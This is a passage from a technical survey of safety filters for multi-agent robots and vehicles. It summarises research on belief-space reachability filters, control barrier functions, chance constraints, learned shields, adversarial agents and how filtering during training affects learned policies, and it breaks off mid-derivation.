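The filter applies reachability analysis to the physical state $x$ and the belief $b$ together. The analysis assumes that the robot takes its best action, the other agent takes the action in $\hat U$ that is worst for the robot, and the belief changes with what the robot observes. The value function therefore reflects how soon the robot is likely to learn enough to rule out a dangerous possibility, whereas an ordinary worst-case filter assumes that the current uncertainty will never shrink.

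In the test scenario, a car meets a person crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a faster Segway rider and is heading for one of nine places. The state has 18 variables, far too many to compute the value function on a grid, so the researchers trained a neural network to approximate it. They also trained the simulated person to cause accidents. The person learned to move ambiguously, which kept the car uncertain about the person's type.

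The car stayed safe in 94.3 per cent of 1,000 trials and completed its task in 99.8 per cent. With a filter trained in the same way but without beliefs, it stayed safe in 77.7 per cent and completed its task in 37.6 per cent. An exact worst-case filter would never fail from inside its safe set, so the second filter's safety failures must come from errors in the trained network or from trials that started outside that set.

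The filter has a proof of safety if its value function is exact and the other agent's action always lies in $\hat U$. Neither condition is realistic for a trained network facing a deceptive person. Hu therefore measures how often the complete system fails, using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns test results into a bound on future errors. The procedure samples $N$ starting states, simulates each encounter and counts the failures $k$. If

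$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom Ni\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}\ \le\ \beta,$$

then the true failure rate is at most $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$. The sum is the chance of seeing $k$ failures or fewer if the true rate were $\epsilon$.

Most failures occurred when the car had misjudged the person. The new method, called the Joint Inference-Safety Test (JIST), therefore verifies and uses the filter only where inference is likely to be reliable. A classifier, trained on a million simulated starts, predicts whether the person's actions will stay inside $\hat U$ throughout the encounter. It rejected 4.67 per cent of the starts in a test set. Both verifications below used 20,000 encounters of 10 seconds and a confidence of 99.999 per cent:

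| | All starts in the learned safe set | Only starts with trusted inference |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 438 | 107 |
| Failures in which inference was also wrong | 338 | 101 |
| Certified safety rate | 97.34% | 99.21% |

The higher rate applies to an easier set of encounters, so these percentages alone don't show that the car is safer. Comparing the methods at the same certified rate is more informative. Direct verification can also reach a higher rate by requiring a larger margin everywhere, but it then rejects many more starts than JIST does. If the car rejects a start, it must hand control back to a driver or switch to a more cautious filter that ignores beliefs. Hu recommends adding the cautious filter as a further layer wherever inference is poor.

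The certificate holds for the simulated distribution of starting conditions and one fixed adversary, not for every person. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures, which is plausible but unproven. The method also assumes that the filter's interventions do not change the distribution of encounters, although people react to what a car does. The test involved one car and one person, so it gives no evidence about a team whose members all try to infer one another's intentions.

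### Sharing what the filters do

Robots on the same team can tell one another their intentions, which is easier than inferring them. In *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Network Bridging*, Galliera, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024) trained drones to form a chain of radio links between two moving targets. When a drone's filter blocks a move because of a neighbour, both drones receive a signal attached to the link between them.

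As in the contingency method described earlier, each drone reserves a region that no other drone's region may overlap. The region is an ellipsoid around the drone's current target point, and the controller keeps the drone inside it. Before moving its target point a small step, the drone checks the new ellipsoid against those of all drones in radio range, and keeps the old point if any overlap. Two drones can communicate when their communication zones overlap. Each drone's ellipsoid lies inside its zone, so any two drones that could collide can communicate. The proof requires neighbours to keep their target points fixed during the check.

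In these tests, all the drones flew with the filter. Drones that had also trained with the filter and the shared signal averaged 50.1 per cent communication coverage between the targets and 20.5 filter interventions per episode. Drones that had trained with neither averaged 37.6 per cent coverage and 27.0 interventions. Adding a penalty for each intervention cut interventions to 15.3 per episode but also lowered coverage to 45.0 per cent.

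The comparison doesn't isolate the value of sharing, since the first group differed in two ways. A second experiment comes closer by limiting each drone's signal to whether its filter had acted, without identifying the neighbour involved. With this limited signal, the team earned less reward in training and triggered the filter more often. Knowing which neighbour to make room for seems to help, but no group trained with the filter and no signal, so the experiments don't measure the full effect of sharing.

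In *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition* (Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues, 2026), two aerial robots and one ground robot learn what to communicate as they search for three targets. They exchange messages of 16 numbers when within 4.5 m of each other. The reward includes a bonus for sending dissimilar messages, on the theory that similar ones waste channel capacity.

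The team earned its highest reward with this bonus, but that total includes the bonus, which can add up to 20 points per robot over 100 steps, compared with 10 for covering a target. In 200 test runs, teams typically found one or two targets with or without the bonus, though they divided the work more evenly with it. The paper reports no collision counts, so it doesn't show whether better messages make a team safer.

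The filter in this system doesn't depend on the learned messages. It scales down the proposed action until the robot's path for the next 0.1 seconds avoids everywhere its neighbours could reach in that time. Because an aerial robot's action is a force, scaling it to zero makes the robot coast instead of brake. A fast robot may therefore have no safe option left, so the filter can't guarantee safety beyond the next step.

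### When messages fail

The methods differ most in what remains of their guarantees when communication breaks down:

| Method | What an agent needs from others | If messages stop |
|---|---|---|
| Error margin with fixed shares | That they keep to their own share | Guarantee holds while the agent's own sensors stay within the error limit |
| Graph barrier (Zhang and colleagues) | The states of all neighbours within range, by sensor or radio | A neighbour whose data are missing counts as absent, so the theorem no longer applies |
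| Barrier on the joint belief (Ahmadi and colleagues) | Every observation, at once | No guarantee |
| Belief-space filter (Hu) | Nothing by radio | Certified rate unchanged |
| Separate ellipsoids (Galliera and colleagues) | Neighbours' target points, held fixed during a check | Safe only if the agent keeps its old target point |
| Worst-case reach (Calzolari and colleagues) | Current positions | One-step check still works if sensors supply the positions |

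The ellipsoid method could be safe without any messages, since a drone that keeps its target point stays inside its own ellipsoid. But a drone with a broken radio receives no messages, just like a drone with no neighbours, so its filter finds nothing to check against and lets it move. If neighbours exchanged regular signals, a drone could detect when those from a known neighbour stopped arriving and hold its position.

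A robot can also treat an old message as an inaccurate measurement. If a neighbour has a top speed of 1 m/s and last reported its position half a second ago, the position error has grown by at most 0.5 m. In the speed-controlled example, allowing for this error at an estimated gap of 3 m lowers the permitted closing speed from 1 m/s to 0.75 m/s. The permitted speed at a given gap keeps falling until a new message arrives. This works only for neighbours the robot already knows about. To avoid one that has never sent a message, the robot needs its own sensor that covers the full stopping distance.

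## When the model of the dynamics is wrong

A filter with perfect sensors can still fail if it predicts the wrong motion. What it can guarantee depends on what the designer knows about such errors:

| What the designer knows | What a filter can guarantee |
|---|---|
| A limit on the disturbance | No violations while the disturbance stays within the limit |
| The probability distribution of random noise | A limit on the probability of a violation, per step or over a fixed number of steps |
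| A probability distribution over possible dynamics | The same, averaged over the possible dynamics |
| How far off a learned filter's past predictions were | A limit on the long-run share of wrong predictions |
| Only which past actions caused violations | Nothing in advance |
| What uncooperative agents are physically able to do | No violations, if the other agents can outweigh their worst actions |

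### A disturbance with a known limit

Take the two robots that control their speeds directly. They are 3 m apart, the gain is 0.5 per second, and the filter permits a closing speed of 1 m/s. Now suppose that slipping wheels can make the gap shrink up to 0.1 m/s faster than the robots intend. The filter then ensures only that

$$\dot h\ \ge\ -0.5\,h-0.1.$$

The right-hand side reaches zero at $h=-0.2$, so the margin can fall to −0.2 m, which leaves the robots 0.8 m apart instead of 1 m. It falls no further because the filter then commands them to back away at 0.1 m/s, which cancels the disturbance.

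To prevent the violation, the filter can reserve room for the worst case. Let the true dynamics be $\dot s=f(s)+g(s)\,\mathbf a+w$, where the disturbance $w$ is never larger than $\bar w$. It can lower $\dot h$ by at most $\|\nabla h(s)\|\,\bar w$, so the robust barrier condition is

$$\nabla h(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+g(s)\,\mathbf a\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(s)+\|\nabla h(s)\|\,\bar w.$$

Any action that satisfies the tightened condition also satisfies the original condition under the true dynamics, so the original safety proof applies. For the two robots at 3 m, the permitted closing speed falls from 1.0 to 0.9 m/s. This has the same effect as raising the minimum distance to 1.2 m, and the robots stop there if the disturbance never occurs. With a gain of 2 per second, the same disturbance would add only 0.05 m to the effective minimum distance.

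The robots also need enough power to counter the disturbance. If they control their accelerations, a disturbance of 0.1 m/s² reduces their combined braking from 1.0 to 0.9 m/s². At a closing speed of 2 m/s, they then need 2.2 m to stop instead of 2.0 m. A disturbance of 1 m/s² would cancel their braking, so no filter could stop them.

A real filter also measures the state at intervals and holds each action between measurements. *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2021) adds a margin that covers both the disturbance and the change in the state between measurements. With measurements every 0.1 s, the gap between the two robots can change by up to 0.21 m from one to the next. This adds about 0.1 m/s to the margin and lowers the permitted closing speed at 3 m to about 0.8 m/s. The extra caution is unnecessary here,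 since the robots could not reach the minimum distance within 0.1 s at the speeds the filter allows, but the general formula has to cover systems that change faster.

### Random noise and chance constraints

Engineers often model gusts and sensor errors as Gaussian noise. Such noise has no upper limit, so a filter can't rule out a violation, but a chance constraint can limit its probability.

Safaoui, Vinod and colleagues (2023), in *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning*, use chance constraints to coordinate a team of drones. They train the policy with a single drone among fixed obstacles, so it learns to reach a target but takes no account of other drones. This is easier than training several agents together, and the same policy works for a team of any size. In flight, a central computer repeats three steps every 0.1 seconds:

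1. It predicts the next ten steps of each drone under the learned policy.
2. It finds the closest set of control sequences that satisfies the chance constraints for every pair of drones, every obstacle and the edge of the workspace.
3. It sends each drone the first control in its sequence.

For two drones of radius $r$ with predicted average positions $\bar x_i$ and $\bar x_j$, the constraint is

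$$z\cdot(\bar x_i-\bar x_j)\ \ge\ 2r+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta).$$

Here $z$ is the direction from one drone to the other in the learned policy's plan, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their relative position in that direction, and $\delta$ is the permitted risk. The factor $\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$ comes from the Gaussian distribution and equals 3.09 for a risk of 0.1 per cent. If $\sigma$ is 2 cm, the drones must plan to stay about 6 cm further apart than their bodies require. Uncertainty grows along the plan, so a later step with a $\sigma$ of 5 cm needs about 15 cm of extra separation. Because the computer fixes $z$ in advance, the constraint is linear and the problem is a quadratic program.

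The extra distance depends heavily on the noise being Gaussian. If the designer knows only its mean and variance, the factor for the same risk rises from 3.09 to 31.6, and the extra distance grows from 6 cm to 63 cm.

The filter must also have a solution at the next step, a property called recursive feasibility. An ordinary predictive filter can always continue its previous plan, but here each new measurement shifts the estimated positions, so the old plan may no longer satisfy the constraints. Safaoui and colleagues therefore constrain where each plan ends. They compute an avoid set, the states from which a collision is inevitable, and a viability set, the states from which a drone can stay inside the workspace. Each plan must end outside the avoid set and inside the viability set, with at most a 10 per cent probability of violating each condition.

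These conditions make a dead end less likely but do not rule it out. The calculation ignores all noise after the end of the plan, which the researchers consider a mild simplification because the filter replans often. It also checks each pair of drones separately, so a plan could still end in a leaky corner.

In 100 simulated missions, the team succeeded 99 times with the end conditions and 92 times without them. The end conditions also shortened the median mission from 325 to 236 steps, possibly because the drones kept further apart. A planner with the same chance constraints but no learned policy or end conditions succeeded 55 times. Failures include solver breakdowns as well as collisions, so the failure rates are not collision rates. Six real drones flew safely among seven obstacles in a 3 by 3 m space, and each calculation took less than 0.06 seconds.

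The permitted risk of 0.1 per cent applies to each pair of drones at each step. Six drones form 15 pairs, so a mission of 236 steps applies it 3,540 times. These risks add up to 354 per cent, which sets no limit on the risk for the whole mission. The true risk is much lower because most pairs are far apart most of the time, but the constraints do not guarantee this.

### A distribution over possible dynamics

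When drones carry a load together, its weight may be unknown. If the drones have collected some flight data, a statistical model can turn it into a probability distribution over possible dynamics. Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025) build a safety filter on such a distribution in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*.

One method first trains a safe policy solely to avoid a cost that is high in unsafe states. Its value function $V(s)$ is the expected future cost, averaged over the noise and the possible dynamics. The barrier is $h(s)=\xi-V(s)$, where the threshold $\xi$ is low enough that every state with $h\ge 0$ satisfies the safety rule.

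The filter has to judge an action by the margin $h(s')$ that it leads to, which is now uncertain. The average would hide a small chance of a serious violation, so the filter uses an exponential risk measure:

$$-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-\beta h(s')}\big]\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(s)+\epsilon.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets the degree of risk aversion, and $\epsilon$ is an additional margin. Suppose the next margin is 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, so its average is 0.8. The left-hand side is 0.51 for $\beta=1$ and −0.54 for $\beta=5$, and it approaches the worst case of −1 as $\beta$ grows.

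The agents know one another's states but choose their actions at the same moment, so none of them can check this condition for the joint action. Each agent first looks for an action that satisfies the condition whatever the others do. If at least one agent finds such an action, the whole team satisfies the condition for that step. An agent that finds none stays close to the safe policy's action. The safe policy satisfies a stricter condition than the filter requires, and the agents divide the difference equally, so each agent in a team of four may use up a quarter of it. If no agent finds such an action, they all stay close to the safe policy, and their combined deviation is small enough to satisfy the condition. The team therefore satisfies the condition in every case, without the agents having to agree on which rule to use.

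Lederer and colleagues prove that the probability of a violation within $K$ steps is at most

$$1-\big(1-e^{-\beta((1-\alpha)h(s_0)+\epsilon)}\big)\big(1-e^{-\beta\epsilon}\big)^{K-1}.$$

To keep the bound below about 1 per cent for 100 steps, $\beta\epsilon$ must be at least 9.2. The experiments use $\epsilon=0$, which makes the last factor zero and the bound 100 per cent for any period longer than one step. The proof also multiplies the probabilities of single steps, which suits dynamics that vary independently from step to step better than an unknown weight that stays the same for the whole flight.

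The experiments therefore show how the filter behaves but do not test its guarantee. In one simulation, two agents pull a passive mass towards a target with springs of unknown strength, and nothing may move past a limit just beyond the target. The unfiltered policy overshot the limit. The filter slowed the agents and performed almost as well as a central filter, although neither prevented every violation. In another simulation, two to four agents must move towards the same point without coming too close to one another. Violations became rarer as $\beta$ rose and more common as the team grew. Higher risk aversion noticeably worsened task performance only with four agents.

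The filter estimated the risk measure from five random samples. Five samples miss a one-in-ten outcome 59 per cent of the time, although the measure is meant to account for such outcomes. Each agent also needs the state of the whole team. Lederer and colleagues say the worst-case calculation limits the method to small teams.

### Correcting a learned filter as it runs

A distribution over dynamics helps only if it includes the true dynamics, and conditions may change after training in ways that nobody has modelled. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents a filter that measures its own errors and adjusts how conservative it is accordingly. The paper tests it on one vehicle that receives camera images.

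A neural network predicts a safety value for the action that the task policy proposes. After the vehicle acts, the next image allows a better estimate of what that value should have been. The filter records how much the prediction exceeded this estimate and sets a margin $q_t$ that would have covered most of these past errors. The task policy may act only if the predicted value of its action exceeds a threshold by at least $q_t$. Otherwise a learned safe policy takes over.

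The share of past errors that the margin leaves uncovered, $p_t$, changes after every step:

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+\lambda\,(p-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $p$ is the target error rate, $\lambda$ is the learning rate, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the prediction was too high by more than $q_t$ and 0 otherwise. In one experiment $p$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.05, so an error lowers $p_t$ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and a correct prediction raises $p_t$ by 0.01. Four correct predictions balance one error, so the error rate settles at 20 per cent.

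The theorem behind the method needs no assumption about how the errors arise. After $T$ steps, the error rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max\{p_1,\,1-p_1\}+\lambda}{\lambda\,T}.$$

With the settings above and a starting value $p_1$ of 0.2, this is $17/T$. The error rate can't exceed 21.7 per cent over the first 1,000 steps, but it could be 37 per cent over the first 100.

A long-run rate guarantees nothing about any particular step. A car could make 80 correct predictions on an open road and 20 wrong ones beside an obstacle, and still meet an 80 per cent target. After many errors, the margin becomes infinite and the safe policy acts at every step until $p_t$ recovers. These steps all count as correct, so they can bring the rate back to target even after errors have led to a crash. The rate is also measured over all steps, so if the task policy acts in only half of them,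 up to 40 per cent of its actions could lead to values below the safety threshold.

An error here is a wrong prediction of a learned value, not a collision. The learned value may itself be wrong, and the safe policy is uncertified, so Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee.

Their experiments also use the learned value to decide which steps were unsafe. When random disturbances affected a simulated car's speed and steering, it had 17.8 unsafe steps per run without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with the adaptive one. In a harder task with more complex dynamics and movable obstacles, 287 of 1,000 steps were unsafe without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with an adaptive filter with a target error rate of 10 per cent. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive one.

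The error rates of the individual agents in a team can add up. If five agents each have an error rate of 20 per cent and their errors never coincide, one of them is wrong at every step.

### Learning a shield or barrier without a model

All the shields described so far start from a finite model and a safety rule. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) trains shields without either. All agents see the full state, and after each joint action they learn only whether it caused a violation.

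Each agent $i$ has a network $F_i(s,a_i)$ that scores its own actions between 0 and 1, and each agent's shield permits only actions that score above 0.5. To make every combination of permitted actions safe, Melcer and colleagues use the Individual-Global Safe principle, which requires the joint action's score $F$ to be at least as high as the lowest individual score. If a joint action is unsafe and $F$ has correctly learned to score it near 0, at least one agent must score its own action near 0, and that agent's shield blocks it.

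The networks obey this principle by design, because the joint score is

$$F(s,\mathbf a)=\max\Big\{D(s,\mathbf a),\ \min_i F_i(s,a_i)\Big\},$$

where $D$ is another learned function. The doorway example shows why $D$ is necessary. Suppose robot 1 may enter or wait, and robot 2 has to wait. Robot 2 then gives entering a low score, although it is safe for robot 2 to enter while robot 1 waits. $D$ can give this joint action a high score without permitting robot 2 to enter. Without $D$, training would raise robot 2's score for entering whenever robot 1 had waited and lower it whenever both had entered.

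Training discourages $D$ from scoring joint actions highly when the individual scores already do so. Otherwise $D$ could learn everything by itself, and training would do little to make the individual shields permit more than one action each. Each agent's scores are divided by its highest score, so its top action always scores 1 and its shield always permits at least that action. That action may be unsafe, particularly early in training.

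Because the shield changes while the policies are learning, it sometimes blocked an action that a policy had already made about $10^{200}$ times as likely as the next most likely one. The resulting update was so large that the calculation failed. Melcer and colleagues solved this by limiting how much more likely a policy can make one action than another.

They tested the method with two agents on a grid and in two small kitchens from the game Overcooked. In all three settings, unsafe actions fell to zero by the end of training. On the grid, agents without a shield first learned to collide on purpose, because a collision ended the episode and stopped the small penalty for each step. The shield blocked this shortcut, and the shielded agents earned the highest reward. In the kitchens, shielded agents earned almost as much as unshielded agents, which kept colliding until late in training. Agents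 given a large collision penalty instead of a shield failed to learn the task.

The method can't protect the agents while they learn, because they must cause violations to find out which actions are unsafe. It also assumes that every state has a safe joint action. This assumption fails for robots with momentum, and a shield that learns only from immediate violations would not keep them from going too fast to brake in time. Melcer and colleagues suggest treating any action that leads to a state with no safe joint action as unsafe, but they leave this to future work.

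DG-PPO, the method in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, does look beyond the next step. It learns from whole simulated runs, so it needs a simulator but no equations for the dynamics. In each round of training, the algorithm

1. runs the current policy with random exploration, to find out which actions earn more reward;
2. runs a version of the policy that always takes its most likely action, and trains a network to predict how far the safety rule will be broken from each state onwards;
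3. uses this prediction as a graph barrier function and updates the policy with a loss that treats reward and safety separately.

The runs used for the barrier exclude exploration because the theorem that justifies using the prediction as a barrier applies to a deterministic policy. But training only approximates that prediction, and in tests by Choi and colleagues the method failed when the team grew from four drones to eight. Lederer and colleagues add that such barriers assume deterministic dynamics and need neighbouring agents to coordinate their actions.

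A designer who lacks a full model may still know some facts that matter for safety. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend to teams a single-agent method that uses such knowledge. The designer writes a short program of logical rules, which calculates from uncertain sensor readings how likely each action is to be safe. The shield then multiplies the policy's probability for each action by this likelihood and rescales the results:

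$$\pi^+(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

Suppose each robot at the doorway enters with a probability of 80 per cent, and its shield rates entering as 50 per cent safe and waiting as completely safe. The shield lowers the probability of entering to 67 per cent. The chance that both robots enter falls from 64 to 44 per cent, which is still far from safe.

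Chatterji and Acar prove that a shielded team is, in expectation, at least as safe as the same team without shields, as judged by the agents' own shields. They note that this does not hold at every step. The method can also enforce hard rules, because an agent never takes an action if the program gives it a likelihood of zero.

The experiments are games in which "safe" means cooperative. In a hunting game on a grid, two unshielded agents almost never hunted a stag together, while agents with a strict shield did so about 77 times per episode. In teams of five, shielding only some of the agents also made the team more cooperative, especially when all the agents shared one policy network. These results show that the shields can steer behaviour, but they provide little evidence about collisions between robots. The logical calculation also becomes computationally demanding as the numbers of states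 and actions grow.

### Agents outside the team's control

Many of the earlier methods assume that every agent runs its filter. A hijacked drone or a human driver may not. Usevitch and Panagou consider the worst case, in which known adversaries do everything in their power to cause a violation. The safe set has a single barrier $h$ for the whole team, and each agent contributes a part $\dot h_i$ to its rate of change. The normal agents $\mathcal N$ have to outweigh the worst that the adversaries $\mathcal A$ can do:

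$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal N}\dot h_i(a_i)+\sum_{j\in\mathcal A}\min_{a_j}\dot h_j(a_j)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the margin for disturbances and for the time between measurements.

Suppose one of the two speed-controlled robots is an adversary that always approaches at 1 m/s. Without disturbances, the other robot must stand still at a gap of 3 m, back away at 0.5 m/s at 2 m, and at its full 1 m/s at 1 m. It stays safe as long as it has room behind it. If a disturbance adds 0.1 m/s to the closing speed, the robot would need to retreat at 1.1 m/s to hold the 1 m gap, which it can't do, and the adversary eventually gets too close.

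The agents do not need a central computer or synchronised clocks. Each normal agent broadcasts its action whenever it chooses a new one, and the others use the latest action they have received. The margin is increased to allow for irregular timing. The team stays safe if the condition holds at every step, but Usevitch and Panagou do not establish in general when actions that satisfy it exist. They prove safety for a simpler strategy, in which all normal agents do all they can to restore the margin whenever it becomes small. This works if their combined effort outweighs that of the adversaries everywhere near the boundary. The team also must know which agents are adversaries, and the paper does not cover how to identify them.

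Some team members may also be unable to see an uncooperative agent. *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that at least one team member observes each uncontrollable agent. The members pass estimates to their neighbours until each has an estimate of every agent's state. The error in these estimates is bounded but never reaches zero.

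Each member $i$ then calculates the barrier from its estimates and subtracts a correction $\vartheta_i$:

$$\hat h_i=h(\text{estimated states})-\vartheta_i,\qquad 0<h-\hat h_i<\rho_i(t).$$

The correction adjusts continuously to keep $\hat h_i$ below the true barrier $h$, with a gap smaller than a limit $\rho_i(t)$ that shrinks over time. If any one member keeps its own $\hat h_i$ nonnegative, the true barrier is positive and the team is safe, even if the uncontrollable agents do not cooperate.

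This caution can keep robots farther apart than safety requires. In the paper's simulation, two robots are safe if their centres are at least 0.2 m apart, and the limit $\rho_i$ shrinks to 0.15. Because the barrier uses squared distances, the filter may require them to stay as much as 0.44 m apart.

The simulation has three controllable robots and one uncontrollable robot, with three obstacles between them. One controllable robot has to follow the uncontrollable one closely without hitting it. All the barriers stayed positive throughout the single run the paper reports. The uncontrollable robot was driving to its own goal and was not trying to cause a collision.

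The method also requires each member to know the true barrier's current value, not just an estimate. Peng and colleagues argue that a robot can measure its distance to a neighbour directly, but the barrier's value is harder to obtain when it depends on agents the robot can't sense. They also assume in their proof that each robot's quadratic program has a solution. They don't show that the solution stays within the robot's speed limits, so an uncontrollable agent faster than the team could still force a collision.

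## Learning above, under and without the filter

A safety filter that is active during training affects what the policies learn as well as what the team does. When the filter replaces a proposed action, the agents receive the reward for the replacement and never observe what their own action would have led to. This matters most if the designer later wants to remove the filter, for example because it needs a central computer.

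### What the filter removes from the training data

Suppose the two speed-controlled robots are 3 m apart and their permitted closing speed is 1 m/s. Whether both propose 1 m/s, 0.8 m/s or 0.6 m/s, the barrier filter slows each to 0.5 m/s, so the next state and reward are the same. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. It arises whenever a filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, because all unsafe actions on a line perpendicular to the boundary of the safe actions have the same nearest safe action.

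A critic trained on this data gives all three proposals the same value, which is correct while the filter is active. Without the filter, two robots that both drive at 1 m/s reach the minimum distance after one second. The critic therefore overvalues unsafe proposals when the filter is off, and training does not teach the policy to avoid them.

Aliasing can also slow learning when the filter stays in place. Suppose the team would get the highest reward if both robots drove at 0.3 m/s, but both now propose 1 m/s. Lowering both proposals to 0.9 m/s does not change the reward, so the policy gets no signal to slow down until it happens to try speeds below 0.5 m/s. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated quadrotor whose policy settled on an unsafe action, which the filter corrected to a safe but suboptimal one.

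In a team, the correction also depends on what the other robots propose. If robot 1 proposes 0.5 m/s, the filter leaves that speed unchanged when robot 2 also proposes 0.5 m/s, but lowers it to 0.25 m/s when robot 2 proposes 1 m/s. Robot 1 gets different results from the same proposal and may not be able to observe why.

The second gap in the data is that near-collisions rarely occur, so the agents get little practice at escaping from them. This matters only if the filter fails or the designer removes it.

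A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, as above, or as part of the policy. When it is part of the policy, the critic learns the values of executed actions only, and the learning algorithm differentiates through the filter's optimisation. The critic is then accurate, but the filter's output does not change when a proposed action moves perpendicular to the boundary, so the learning signal disappears in the filter instead. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal values are the same in both versions. For algorithms with random policies and a critic that evaluates only states, the updates are also identical. For deterministic policies the updates differ, and aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy.

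The usual remedy is a penalty on the squared size of the correction, $w\,\|\mathbf a_{\text{prop}}-\mathbf a_{\text{safe}}\|^2$. With $w=1$, the penalty is 0.5 if both robots propose 1 m/s and 0.18 if both propose 0.8 m/s, so they again have a reason to slow down. But the penalty also changes the training objective. When Choi and colleagues penalised drones for every correction, the drones mostly learned to stay away from one another.

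### When the filter should be active

Adding the filter only at deployment makes training faster because no filter has to run, and the agents can learn from collisions, which are harmless in a simulator. Safaoui and colleagues could even train their policy with a single drone. However, a policy trained without the filter may keep proposing an action that the filter keeps blocking in operation. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) argues that training without the filter often makes a controller perform worse and less robustly. In the paper's simulations and flights with a Crazyflie drone, performance improved when the policy trained with the filter and could learn to account for it.

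When the filter is active in both training and deployment, the agents learn under the conditions they will meet later. The critic's values are then correct for the deployed system, despite the aliasing. Training on real robots also requires a filter from the start. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not lower the best achievable performance, although many researchers have worried that it limits what a policy can learn. However, the filter has to run at every training step, and a policy that has always had a filter may depend on it completely.

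The third option is to filter only during training. The deployed team then doesn't need to run the filter or support any communication it requires. But the policy has to avoid collisions by itself, and both gaps in the data make that hard to learn. When Carr and colleagues removed a shield after initial learning, violations were common if they removed it suddenly and rare if they phased it out.

### Choosing skills above a barrier filter

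If the filter is permanent, it can handle safety while the agents learn to coordinate. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) splits each agent's decisions into two levels. A high-level policy chooses a skill, which for a car is cruising, speeding up, slowing down, or changing lane to the left or right. A low-level controller carries out the skill until it is complete or a time limit expires, and the car then chooses its next skill without waiting for the other cars.

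The low-level controller solves a quadratic program at every step. It has a barrier condition for each neighbour and each road boundary, which it must satisfy, and a target condition, which it may relax:

$$\dot h_j\ge-\alpha_j h_j\ \text{ for every constraint } j,\qquad \dot V\le-\eta V+e.$$

Here $V$ measures the distance from the skill's target, for example $V=(v-v_{\text{des}})^2$ for a desired speed, and the program penalizes the relaxation $e$. An accelerating car therefore approaches its desired speed only as far as the barrier conditions allow.

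A neural network sets the gains, the penalty on relaxation and other parameters from the car's observations. The learning algorithm differentiates through the program to train this network, so the filter is part of the policy here. Both levels learn at the same time, and all cars share the same networks.

The safety theorem states that cars stay safe if they satisfy all their barrier conditions and are safe when each constraint first appears. It does not show that an action satisfying all the conditions always exists. The network can resize the safety circles around the cars within fixed limits, so the guarantee applies only to the circles it sets. In the experiments, the filter used a simplified car model to make its predictions, while the simulator used more detailed physics.

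Ahmad and colleagues tested the method in five traffic scenes in the MetaDrive driving simulator. New cars replaced those that arrived or crashed, so traffic never stopped. The table shows the share of cars that reached their destination, compared with the best of four other learning methods:

| Scene | Cars at a time | Best other method | HMARL-CBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 15 | 48% | 99% |
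| Intersection | 30 | 73% | 97% |
| Roundabout | 30 | 85% | 99% |
| Bottleneck | 25 | 75% | 99% |
| Tollgate | 40 | 11% | 99% |

The other methods had to learn to drive without a vehicle model or ready-made skills, but they trained for more than three times as many iterations. Versions of HMARL-CBF with other learning algorithms had success rates between 93 and 99 per cent. The failures include crashes and leaving the road, which the paper does not count separately.

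Ablation tests show what each level contributes. When the cars chose their skills at random, 65 to 94 per cent still arrived, depending on the scene, but journeys through the bottleneck took more than twice as long. When a controller without barrier conditions carried out the skills, no cars arrived in four of the scenes and 14 per cent arrived in the intersection scene. When the parameters were fixed at the limits of their range instead of learned, 52 per cent of cars arrived in the merging scene and none elsewhere, though a carefully tuned fixed filter would probably have done better.

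The skills also worked in other scenes. Cars that learned their skills at the intersection and then trained only a new high-level policy succeeded 96 per cent of the time in both the merging and roundabout scenes. The success rate stayed at 94 per cent or higher when the number of cars changed by 5 to 10.

### Subgoals above a constraint manifold

Solving a quadratic program at every training step is slow, so *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix calculation instead. Every eight steps, a learned high-level policy gives each agent a nearby target position, or subgoal. A simple controller proposes an action towards the subgoal, and a safe controller then adjusts that action.

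The safe controller turns each inequality $h(s)\ge 0$ into an equation by adding a slack variable $\mu\ge 0$ that has to equal the margin:

$$c=\mu-h(s)=0.$$

The combinations of $s$ and $\mu$ that satisfy this equation form the constraint manifold. Every point on it is safe because the margin equals a nonnegative number. The slack changes at the rate $\dot\mu=\alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu$, where $u_\mu$ is a bounded virtual action and $\alpha(0)=0$. The closer $\mu$ is to zero, the more slowly it can shrink, as with a control barrier function.

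To stay on the manifold, the controller needs an action $a$ and a virtual action $u_\mu$ that keep $c$ at zero. This is a linear equation with the solution

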